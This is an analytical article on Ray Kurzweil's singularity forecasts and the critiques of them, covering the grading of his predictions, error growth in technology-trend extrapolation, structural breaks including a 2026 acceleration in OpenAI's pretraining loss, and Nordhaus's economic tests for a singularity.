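Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, responded to the book in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argued that on a graph with a linear scale, an exponential curve seems to turn vertical wherever the graph ends, because the last few doublings dwarf everything before them. If one extends the graph by ten years, the part that looked vertical flattens out and the curve seems to turn vertical at the new end. Kelly expected that a chart drawn in the year 3006 would still show a singularity approaching.

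The position of an exponential curve's knee depends on the scale of the graph, which is a problem for Kurzweil's statement in the book that humanity is reaching the "knee of the curve". In his reply, Kurzweil accepted that an exponential looks the same everywhere but pointed out that its effects differ. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000. The network's later growth from 10 million nodes to 80 million followed a curve of the same shape but had far greater consequences.

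This is a good answer, because the world's population changes slowly while the network keeps doubling. But it means that a curve can date a transformation only when it is compared with something outside the curve, such as the size of the population or the capacity of the brain. Somebody has to choose that comparison, as Kurzweil did when he took a billion human races as his benchmark.

The two men also disagreed about a chart in the book called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, by how long ago each happened and how long the next one took to arrive, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line. Kevin Drum, who wrote for the *Washington Monthly*, noticed that the line stopped about thirty years before the present and extended it. His version suggested that the singularity was happening at that time. Kelly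 added that someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have found a singularity in 1800.

Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He said one can extend a straight line only when time is on a linear scale and the growing quantity is on a logarithmic one, and only after checking that new technologies are available to sustain the trend. He is right that the chart cannot show the future, because on a logarithmic scale of years before the present, the present is infinitely far away and later dates have no position.

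Drum's result was more than a drawing error, because the chart's own dates also imply it. The caption gives two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Each gap is about half the time between the earlier event and when Kurzweil wrote. If that pattern had continued, the next event would have come about seven years after the Web, the one after that three and a half years later, and infinitely many more before the chart's own present. This is hyperbolic growth with a finite-time singularity in about 2004, although the book calls the growth in these charts exponential. No such rush of events occurred, so the pattern either broke down or was partly a product of how people choose events.

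The choice of events is suspect. An event can appear on the chart only if the next one has already happened, so a ten-year-old event can't have a wait of more than ten years. This makes recent waits short whatever the true rate of change. Waits in the distant past tend to be long because list makers leave out events that look minor long afterward.

Kurzweil had anticipated part of this objection. He combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. He also used the work of the physicist Theodore Modis, who had grouped the listed events into 28 "canonical milestones". Combining lists guards well against one person's taste, but it does not remove a bias that all the compilers share, and all of them lived near the end of the timeline. Modis did not accept Kurzweil's conclusion. In *The Singularity Myth*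 (2006), he criticised the use of such subjective milestones and argued that growth of this kind turns out to be the early part of an S-curve.

Kelly also doubted whether human intelligence is enough to start the process. A chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant but can't build a mind cleverer than its own, and people might be in the same position. Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees lack what is needed to create technology at all, including a thumb that can handle objects precisely, while people have already modelled and simulated parts of the brain. But he agreed with Kelly that the Singularity is not a discrete event. If so, 2045 marks a point in a gradual change, and people alive then may not notice anything particular about that year.

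### What he expects beyond the horizon

Kurzweil told Kelly that he was comparing the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, not to infinity. An outside observer cannot easily see past an event horizon, but Kurzweil called this "difficult rather than impossible" because radiation from a black hole may carry some information out. He added that we can reason about the world after the Singularity, just as we can work out what the inside of a black hole is like without seeing it.

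Physicists can describe the region just inside an event horizon because they expect the same equations to hold on both sides. To forecast past the Singularity, Kurzweil likewise needs rules that hold before and after it, though he did not spell this out when he made the comparison.

He has such rules for some of his claims. In the 2005 book, he continues the curve for computing and expects machines to supply most of our intelligence by 2100, and to exceed what human brains can do alone by a factor of "trillions of trillions". He then expects intelligence to use the nearby matter and energy for computation as efficiently as physics allows, and to spread outwards as fast as information can travel. This relies on physical limits, though he also thinks the speed of light might not be absolute.

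Kurzweil's figures suggest a slowdown after 2045. Going from a billion times human intelligence in 2045 to a trillion trillion times in 2100 takes fifty doublings in 55 years, or roughly one a year, compared with one every five months just before 2045. Kurzweil may have meant the 2100 figure loosely, but a slowdown would make sense if the matter and energy within reach were running out.

Kurzweil also forecasts how people will live. He expects that we will be able to live as long as we want, and that tiny robots in the bloodstream will reverse ageing and connect our brains to machines. He predicts that people will spend more and more of their time in virtual reality, where they can take on other bodies, and that there will be no distinction between human and machine. These forecasts depend on particular technologies, so they need much more than continued growth in computing.

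Finally, Kurzweil forecasts what the machines will want. He says that they will be human, though not biological, because they will come from human civilisation, and that they will seem like "devoted servants" to people who remain unenhanced. In an imagined conversation in the book, a machine from 2048 says it feels reverence for its biological heritage. Kurzweil adds that serving biological people would take only a trivial part of the machines' intelligence. Even if that is right, the machines would still have to want to serve people, and coming from human civilisation does not guarantee that they would revere people or want to serve them.

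### Will the curves continue?

Modis's objection matters because the early part of an S-curve gives little sign of its ceiling. On a logistic curve, something that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at nine-tenths of its original percentage rate, though it can double only three more times.

Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology follows an S-curve. He argues that when one reaches its limit, another takes over, so the series as a whole keeps growing exponentially. In a discussion of the book, a defender listed five kinds of computing hardware that had kept the trend going for a century: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. This history is good evidence against the view that computing will stop improving when transistors can't shrink further. But it includes only four replacements, and it doesn't show that the next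 one will arrive on time.

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann denies that technology has been accelerating. He compares his own life since 1956 with his grandmother's, which ran from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent. He had seen computers and the contraceptive pill, and men on the Moon "with little to come of it".

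A reader answered with a list of well over a hundred changes since about 1957, from heart pacemakers to container shipping, and said he had started it expecting to agree with Nordmann. Another pointed out that Nordmann's illustration depended on which inventions he chose. Kurzweil's chart has the same weakness. The fall in child mortality is better evidence because it is a measurement, but it can't settle the question alone, since child mortality can't fall by more than 100 percent.

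Nordmann's second argument is that people assume the exponential growth seen in computer chips will occur in fields where it does not apply. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held partly because the industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. Other fields have no such plan. His example is the speed of communication between brains and computers, which rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about one word, a minute in 2006. Enthusiasts expected it to match speech by 2020. Nordmann thought they were ignoring how hard the user has to concentrate.

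Later results partly support both sides. In 2023 Willett and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a paralysed woman with electrodes implanted in her brain could communicate at 62 words a minute, a bit under half the speed of ordinary conversation. This was far faster than Nordmann's argument suggested. But it implies a doubling about every three years since 2006, whereas the enthusiasts had started from a doubling time of less than a year.

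One of Nordmann's readers made the more basic point that a singularity doesn't require a history of accelerating technology, though such a history is supporting evidence. If someone builds an AI that can improve itself, it doesn't matter how many inventions there were in 1950 compared with 2000. This reply works for the idea of an intelligence explosion but not for Kurzweil's date, because he calculates it from the curves.

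### Does more computing mean more wealth?

In *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), the economist John Quiggin was willing to accept that computing would keep getting cheaper, but asked how much difference it would make to everything else. He noted that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach Australia by sea, as it would have in his great-grandfather's time, and that the average American was spending more time in the car than a generation earlier.

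His argument uses the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the quantity people buy responds to a change in price. When the price falls, total spending stays the same if the elasticity is 1, rises if it is above 1, and falls if it is below 1.

Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, so that it falls about a thousandfold over twenty years. Total spending on computing then rises fourfold if the elasticity is 1.2, and falls to a quarter if it is 0.8. In the first case, computing gradually comes to make up most of the economy, and overall growth moves towards the pace of Moore's law. In the second, computers do much the same things as before at almost no cost, their contribution to growth fades, and the rest of the economy continues as usual. Only an elasticity very close to 1 would keep growth at around the familiar 3 percent. In 2005, Quiggin estimated that it was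 a bit above 1, "but not a lot".

One possible reason for an elasticity near 1 is that many problems become like weather forecasting, where each equal improvement requires multiplying computing power by some factor. Exponential growth in computing would then produce only linear growth in usefulness. Quiggin called such problems "polynomial" and conceded the error when a reader corrected him, but the economic point does not depend on the term.

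Quiggin (2026) reprinted the review in October, in *The Singularity has been postponed*, because he thought it already contained the analysis needed for current debates about AI and growth. He reprinted it again on 29 November, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, with a new introduction. He wrote that AI will take over the economy if superintelligent agents become a reality. Otherwise, it may transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible" at the time but thought nobody could be sure.

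The elasticity can change, however. Quiggin estimated it when computers could do only a fairly narrow range of jobs. A machine that can do most of what an office worker does has many more potential buyers, so the elasticity could rise sharply as abilities improve. Quiggin's argument shows that Kurzweil can't infer economic growth directly from a chart of computing power, but it doesn't rule out explosive growth.

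Kurzweil's ideas have nevertheless been linked to forecasts of enormous wealth. In an article on his economic claims, the Foundation for American Innovation quotes a forecast that by 2040 the debts people now fear will look like "a molehill". The Foundation asks whether any of this feels true now that more than half of the period has passed. A defender could answer that when growth accelerates, most of the change comes at the end. That is mathematically correct, but one could use the same argument to excuse a lack of progress in almost any year before 2040.

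### Grading the predictions

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. He graded the 2009 list himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, and judged 115 of its 147 predictions correct and another 12 essentially correct. Together these give the 86 percent accuracy that his admirers often repeat.

It is debatable whether many of Kurzweil's predictions came true. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* discusses his 2005 statement that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and surroundings, with images written directly onto the retina. Most people still had visible computers in 2010, but tiny processors had spread into many kinds of objects, so Kurzweil could maintain that he was technically correct.

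In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, tried to get a more independent answer. He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A separate group of volunteers, from a site called Youtopia, also graded them. Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 assessments in total.

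| Who graded | Year predicted | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 14%, including partly right | – |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 65% | 10% |

Even if every undecided case counted in Kurzweil's favour, the first group of volunteers would give him only 54 percent. Some of the gap could come from volunteers not knowing how far a technology had spread, or from how each side divided up the text. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's method splits this into two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, though predicting that local roads would stay conventional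 probably deserves no credit.

The percentages are also hard to compare with anything. Armstrong considered even 30 percent much better than chance, since these were specific claims about a changing world, but he had no figure for chance. A forecaster can raise the score by adding safe predictions, and many of Kurzweil's predictions depend on each other, so one wrong assumption can make several of them fail. The fairest comparison would be with other people's forecasts from 1999, but hardly anyone else wrote them down in such detail. Kurzweil deserves credit for making predictions that others could check.

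Among the predictions for 2019, his volunteers agreed most strongly about the failures. All of them marked five predictions plainly false, mostly ones about virtual reality, such as phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images and an artificial sense of touch. The two statements they rated most accurate were that there would still be a human underclass, and that people would use strong encryption while privacy remained a major political issue.

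One of Kurzweil's failed predictions concerns the curve behind his 2045 date. He predicted that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars would perform 2×10^16 calculations a second. A top Apple desktop, costing over $10,000, performed about 11 trillion, less than a thousandth of that. Graphics processors performed more calculations per dollar but still fell well short. At one doubling a year, a thousandfold shortfall is a ten-year delay.

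Several people have suggested that Kurzweil is ten years early, because his predictions for 2009 looked much better in 2019. If the delay is fixed, his date for the singularity moves from 2045 to 2055. If change instead happens at half the speed he expects, counting from 1999, the date moves to 2091. The results so far can't distinguish these possibilities well, and they may not follow any such rule. But they do conflict with Kurzweil's remark that people overestimate change in the short term and underestimate it in the long term, because his twenty-year forecasts overestimated change more than his ten-year ones.

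Kurzweil predicted effective weight-loss drugs too early, but his date was closer than James Watson's. At a conference in 2003, Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, said that in fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said five to ten years. American regulators approved the drug semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, decades before Watson's date. It works mainly by reducing appetite, so neither man described it correctly.

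### The 2029 forecast and Vinge's window

Kurzweil has kept his two main dates. According to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian report from September, he still expects the decisive advance in AI around 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, when people may multiply their intelligence a millionfold. But his description of 2045 has changed. In 2005 he defined it as the year when newly added computing capacity would be a billion times that of all human brains. In 2024 he wrote of extending our minds "many millions-fold". Both descriptions could be true, but the change makes his forecast harder to prove wrong.

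Kurzweil's forecast that an AI would pass the Turing test in 2029 has done much better. Many people considered it preposterous in 1999, according to The New Republic. By 2024, Kurzweil could reply that an AI had to hide some of its abilities to pass for a person. In 2025, Jones and Bergen found that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a human character, judges in five-minute text conversations took it for the real person 73 percent of the time. If that counts as passing the Turing test, the forecast came true four years early.

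Kurzweil's public bet on the 2029 date with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor sets a stricter standard. The computer has to fool at least two of three expert judges in two-hour interviews. Some definitions of human-level AI go well beyond conversation. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares two forecasts. One is a report that predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI (artificial general intelligence). The other comes from a panel of experts and forecasters whose median date is 2050. The panel requires AI to outdo the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. Depending on the definition, 2029 could turn out to be late, about right or twenty years early.

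Kurzweil was also partly wrong about how machines would reach human-level abilities. He expected the software to come from a detailed understanding of the brain's several hundred regions, which scientists still do not have. Engineers instead trained large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text. This different route doesn't refute him, because in 2006 he had described the study of the brain as something like an "existence proof" that the software was possible. He was also right that much cheaper computing would make human-level abilities possible. It is impressive that a forecast made thirty years ahead came this close.

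Vinge's dates have held up about as well. His 1993 forecast put the event itself between 2005 and 2030, a range that still had four years left in December 2026. People sometimes treat the forecast as having failed in 2023 because it also mentions a period of thirty years, which ended then. Vinge set a higher bar than Kurzweil did, since a machine can pass for human without being superhuman.

### Would a correct date tell us about the time after it?

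If Kurzweil wins his bet and computing keeps getting cheaper, his curves will deserve more trust. That would somewhat support a forecast of how much computing the world will have in 2050, though hardware has been running behind his schedule.

It would lend much less support to his account of life after 2045, which depends heavily on nanotechnology and on remaking the human body. A reader of Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil's predictions about software had done much better than those about hardware and biology, where he expected too much change. His best results are therefore outside the fields these later claims depend on. An accurate computing curve also wouldn't show whether machines will revere the people who made them.

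A correct date wouldn't settle Kurzweil's disagreement with Vinge either, because both men expected something extraordinary by about 2030 from the improvement of computer hardware. Kurzweil thought people could still make meaningful statements about what came next, and Vinge had serious doubts.

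## How far ahead can a trend be extended, and what can be done when it breaks?

Forecasters can extend a trend for decades, and estimate fairly well how wrong they are likely to be, as long as the process behind the trend stays the same. Once the process changes, both the forecast and the error estimate can fail. Statistical methods can detect such a break afterwards and can widen a forecast's range to allow for future breaks like past ones. They offer little help with an unprecedented break, and a singularity would probably be one.

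### How errors grow when nothing changes

Curves like Kurzweil's usually come without a margin of error. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived one and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies.

In their model, a random walk with drift, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks is K, so K = 0.2 means that a typical shock moves the cost by about 20 percent. The shocks are permanent because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost. Fitting a straight line to the data instead treats every departure from the line as temporary, which makes distant forecasts look more certain than they are.

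Suppose a forecaster has m years of data and wants to look τ years ahead. The best estimate of the drift is the average of the m yearly changes. Even with a perfect estimate, τ unpredictable shocks still lie ahead, and together they have a variance of K²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and that mistake is repeated in each of the τ years, which adds K²τ²/m. The total is

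variance of the error ≈ K²(τ + τ²/m)

Shocks and the error in the estimated drift contribute equally to the forecast's uncertainty when it extends as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that, the drift error contributes more.

With K = 0.2 and m = 20, the variance at five years is 0.04 × (5 + 25/20), or 0.25. Its square root is 0.5, and since the errors are measured in logarithms, the typical error is a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.6. The last column of the table allows for the tendency of good years to follow good years, with the strength of that tendency set to best match the historical errors.

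| Years ahead | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, correlated shocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.9 |
| 20 | factor of 3.5 | factor of 5.5 |
| 40 | factor of 9 | factor of 20 |

A typical error of a factor of 3.5 means that if the forecast is $100, the real price has about a two-in-three chance of falling between $29 and $350.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting from dates in the past. For each date, they fitted the drift to the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted until the model allowed for correlated shocks. At the longest distances, progress was slightly slower than predicted. The test also somewhat favoured the method, because it left out 13 technologies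 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which technologies to leave out.

K is 0.02 for American milk, 0.15 for solar panels, 0.24 for transistors and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Technologies that improve quickly tend to have large shocks. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology with K = 0.2 falls in cost by about 21 percent a year.

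An error of a factor of 9 is small relative to the predicted change, because a cost that falls by 21 percent a year falls about 13,000-fold in 40 years. On a 40-year forecast, the price would typically reach a given level 9 to 13 years earlier or later than predicted. On a 20-year forecast, the date would be off by five to seven years. The error keeps growing as the forecast extends, but it shrinks as a proportion of the predicted change. For a technology like this one, then, the formula contains no prediction horizon. Any horizon must come from something the formula leaves out, and the obvious candidate is a change in the drift.

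The formula can also help show when a forecast has missed for reasons other than bad luck. Kurzweil's forecast of computer performance in 2019, made twenty years earlier, was about a thousand times too high. Shocks like those in transistor prices would hardly ever produce such a gap, so he probably assumed too fast a rate of improvement.

### Forecasts that someone has scored

Cost forecasts are unusually easy to check. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of all kinds of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and hardly any study compared their forecasts with a simple baseline, such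 as extending the existing trend.

One of Muehlhauser's examples shows why the baseline matters. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was less than 3 percent too high. But the concentration was already about 327 in 1972, and a prediction of no change would have been only 12 percent off. The forecast overestimated the rise by about a quarter, predicting 53 parts per million when the actual rise was about 42.

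The best-designed studies Muehlhauser found were by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but they mostly covered short periods. In Tetlock's large forecasting tournament of the 2010s, most questions looked one to six months ahead. His earlier study of expert political judgment did include questions about the next 25 years, but none had come due when he published it in 2005. Muehlhauser points out that accuracy in that study only declined towards chance, and by less than he had assumed, although people often cite it as showing that experts do no better than chance beyond five years.

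Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reported the 25-year results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988, 13 people had estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also judged the risk of 40 secessions or border changes. They spent about a minute on each country and could choose probabilities only in steps of 10 percent. About two-thirds of their answers were zero.

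The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. When specialists gave a country a better than even chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew 2.5 times faster than on nuclear weapons as forecasts reached further ahead. Both groups still beat a rule that gave every country the average rate of change, even though that rule used the true rate, which nobody could have known beforehand.

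This is limited evidence that some people can say something useful about events 25 years away. The 25-year results are based on 82 questions and a dozen distinct events, three of them nuclear. Farmer and Lafond stopped at 20 years, a somewhat arbitrary limit beyond which they had little data. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within 50 and 100 years, and nobody can fully score those estimates until 2047 and 2097.

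Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and that the questions turned out to cover "a placid period of history". Forecasters can do well in such a period partly by expecting it to continue. On average, specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years at 11 percent, and the other forecasters put it at 18 percent. The specialists scored better because no war came. If one had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse than the others, at 0.85 against 0.73.

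### When the process changes

The error formula assumes that future drift equals past drift. If the drift changes, the forecast's error grows each year by the size of the change, and the change can't be predicted from K or m. With K = 0.2 and m = 20, a change of just 0.07 a year in the drift produces a larger error after 20 years than the typical error in the table.

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that the worst failures in economic forecasting usually come from shifts of this kind, in which the average level or growth rate of a series changes, and much less from leaving out a variable or measuring an effect imprecisely. As a result, the model that best describes the past may forecast worse than a crude rule. Suppose growth has averaged 3 percent for decades, then moves to 10 percent and stays there. A model built around the old average keeps predicting a return to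 3 percent, so its forecasts are too low every year. The rule "next year will be like this year" makes a large error only in the year of the change.

Robert Lucas, another economist, explained in 1976 why a relationship may change just when people start to rely on it. For years, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, so governments seemed able to trade one for the other. But the pattern depended on how much inflation workers and firms expected. When governments accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, people came to expect it, and the trade-off disappeared. The general point, known as the Lucas critique, is that data on how people behave under one set of rules may be a poor guide to how they will behave under another.

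Lucas wanted economists to build models on things that a policy change doesn't affect, mainly people's preferences and the available technology. This works reasonably well for a tax reform. A singularity would change the technology, and if machines made many of the decisions, it could also change whose preferences count.

### Forecasting with breaks in mind

Forecasters can test whether a break has occurred. The standard test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, compares the fit of a single line with the fit of separate lines before and after a given date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement has to be larger than chance would easily produce. If the forecaster also searches for the date that gives the best fit, a large improvement is more likely to arise by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. Donald Andrews worked out these higher thresholds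 in 1993. The test needs data from both sides of the break, so it can't give advance warning.

Forecasters can also give more weight to recent data, but this makes the estimate noisier. Suppose a technology's drift changed from 3 to 10 percent a year five years ago. Averaging 20 years of data gives 4.75 percent, which is much too low. Using only the last five years removes that bias but doubles the noise. If K is 0.05, the five-year record is clearly better, with a typical error of 2.2 percentage points a year instead of 5.4. If K is 0.2, the 20-year record is better despite the break, because its error is 6.9 points and the five-year record's is 8.9. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that forecasters can often improve their results by keeping some of the data from before a break.

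Farmer and Lafond's errors shrank as they used longer records, at least up to 16 years, beyond which few of their technologies had enough data. This suggests that large breaks had been fairly uncommon in those technologies. In AI, by contrast, one trend has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the longest ones that each model can usually complete. As the post *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR first estimated that this length was doubling every seven months, but mentioned that the doubling time might have been three to five months since 2024. Only six data points supported the faster figure. Results from later models confirmed the faster pace, with a doubling time of about three and a half months. Over two years, the length would grow 11-fold at the slower pace and more than 100-fold at the faster one.

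Another common remedy is to average forecasts from several models or from different lengths of past data. In Tetlock's data, averaging many people's answers helped most at the 25-year horizon. But averaging helps only when the errors partly cancel. Wright's law is an alternative to extending a cost trend through time. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that their errors have the same sign and a similar size in the great majority of cases, so averaging them would give little protection against a break that makes both fail.

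The most ambitious approach is to assume that there will be more breaks and to estimate their size from earlier ones. Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Timmermann did this in 2006 for American interest rates, treating each past period as one draw from a wider range of possible periods. Allowing for future breaks can greatly increase the expected error of a distant forecast. In the earlier example with K = 0.2, suppose that the drift changes on average once every 20 years, typically by 0.1. The typical error at five years rises only from a factor of 1.6 to 1.7, but at 20 years it rises from 3.5 to about 5.5, and at 40 years from 9 to about 50. The extra variance grows with the cube of the number of years ahead, because the effect of an early change in drift accumulates over all the years that follow.

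This gives the forecast something closer to a horizon, because the error now grows faster than the predicted change. Its distance depends on how often breaks occur and how large they are, and a forecaster may have very few past breaks from which to estimate either. Hanson's forecast of the next growth mode uses the same idea with only three past ratios.

### OpenAI's pretraining record in 2026

OpenAI's records provide a recent example of a trend breaking. A language model's training begins with pretraining, a long stage in which it learns to predict text. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts unseen text, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which came out in 2022. He wanted AI developers to compare their models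 on this measure and to use it in shared safety standards.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR by fitting two connected straight lines. The record covers 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

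A forecaster who fitted a single line to the models released through 2025 would have expected the loss to fall by less than 0.02 between February and late November 2026. On the new line, it fell by nearly 0.12. The old trend would not have produced that fall until the middle of 2031, so a forecast made nine months ahead would have been off by more than four years.

Some of the older figures might have made a careful forecaster less confident. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4, released in 2023, about 0.91. That step is larger than three and a half years of progress on the trend line for 2022 to early 2026, so the line's gentle slope seems to average an early jump with a long period in which little happened. A random-walk model would have produced a wide forecast range, because the jump suggested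 that large shocks were possible. It still could not have predicted when the next shock would come, or that it would be a fall.

The new line has at least two possible explanations. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing power it already had. If so, the break would be a catch-up that should end once the backlog is used up. This explanation fits the flat period after GPT-4 well. Alternatively, something may have permanently raised the pace of research, in which case the steep line might continue or become steeper.

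The two readings lead to very different forecasts. Pachocki says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one. The two readings agree up to November, so the data until then can't show which is right, but a few more large models should help to settle it.

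It is also unclear how far the break extends beyond this one measure. Two broader indexes of AI ability, ECI and MCI, show no matching break, according to a METR note of 5 December described in Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A faster fall in loss therefore need not bring an equal gain in ability, which can also speed up while the loss trend stays the same.

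Earlier changes in AI trends were just as uneven. The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up on some measures around the time models began to reason at length before answering, but a single straight line still best fitted results on a programming test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, found that OpenAI's pace on ECI roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company took the lead after its own speedup. The pace of the best models overall did not double twice, so Anthropic's speedup may have been the same change that OpenAI had gone through earlier.

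People may agree that a trend changed but disagree about how. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a METR graph of Anthropic's models and found that the points fitted quite well with a single jump in ability when a larger kind of model arrived, followed by a rise about 1.6 times as fast as before. The original graph showed more of the change as a steeper slope. A jump adds a fixed amount to every later forecast, while a steeper slope adds more each year, so the choice between them matters most for distant forecasts.

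### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

A gradual economic singularity should leave signs in ordinary statistics before it arrives. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) built a model in which capital gradually replaces labour, worked out what those signs would be, and looked for them.

The result depends on how easily capital can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, workers remain a bottleneck, and ever-cheaper machines add less and less to output. If it is above 1, output can keep growing with machines alone. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, quotes a typical run in which the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is constant, and capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year. Growth speeds up although the rate of innovation never changes, because machines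 produce more machines, and capital receives a growing share of income. The growth rate rises without limit, but the model has no finite-time singularity.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model.

| As a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
| --- | --- |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100 percent | It was rising slowly |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Apart from computers, their prices were falling only slowly |
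| Capital grows faster than output | It was growing slightly more slowly |
| Information technology comes to dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising slowly |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

According to the Overcoming Bias post, four of the six predictions had the wrong sign. The other two, capital's share of income and the share of information technology, were moving in the right direction but still had a long way to go. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he concluded overall that there would be no singularity before 2100.

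Later figures somewhat change the result of the first test. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew by more than 2 percent in 2024, compared with roughly 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, so productivity growth was no longer slowing as Nordhaus described. But the 2024 rate was close to the average since the Second World War, so the test showed no acceleration beyond earlier American growth rates.

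Labour's share of income looks more like the model's prediction. Employees' pay and benefits have made up slightly over half of American gross domestic income in recent years, down from about 58 percent around 1970. But much of that decline happened before AI could have had any effect. The rest of gross domestic income also includes taxes and the earnings of the self-employed, so a fall in employees' share isn't all a gain for capital. At the average pace since 1970, employees' share would take more than 250 years to fall to 10 percent.

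That last calculation, like Nordhaus's conclusion about 2100, extends a slow trend in a straight line. This is a questionable way to test for a singularity, since the hypothesis is that slow trends will speed up. The tests are more useful for checking whether an acceleration has already reached the wider economy. For example, the faster fall in OpenAI's loss would show up in them only if better text prediction led to more output, and only after companies had put the new models to use.

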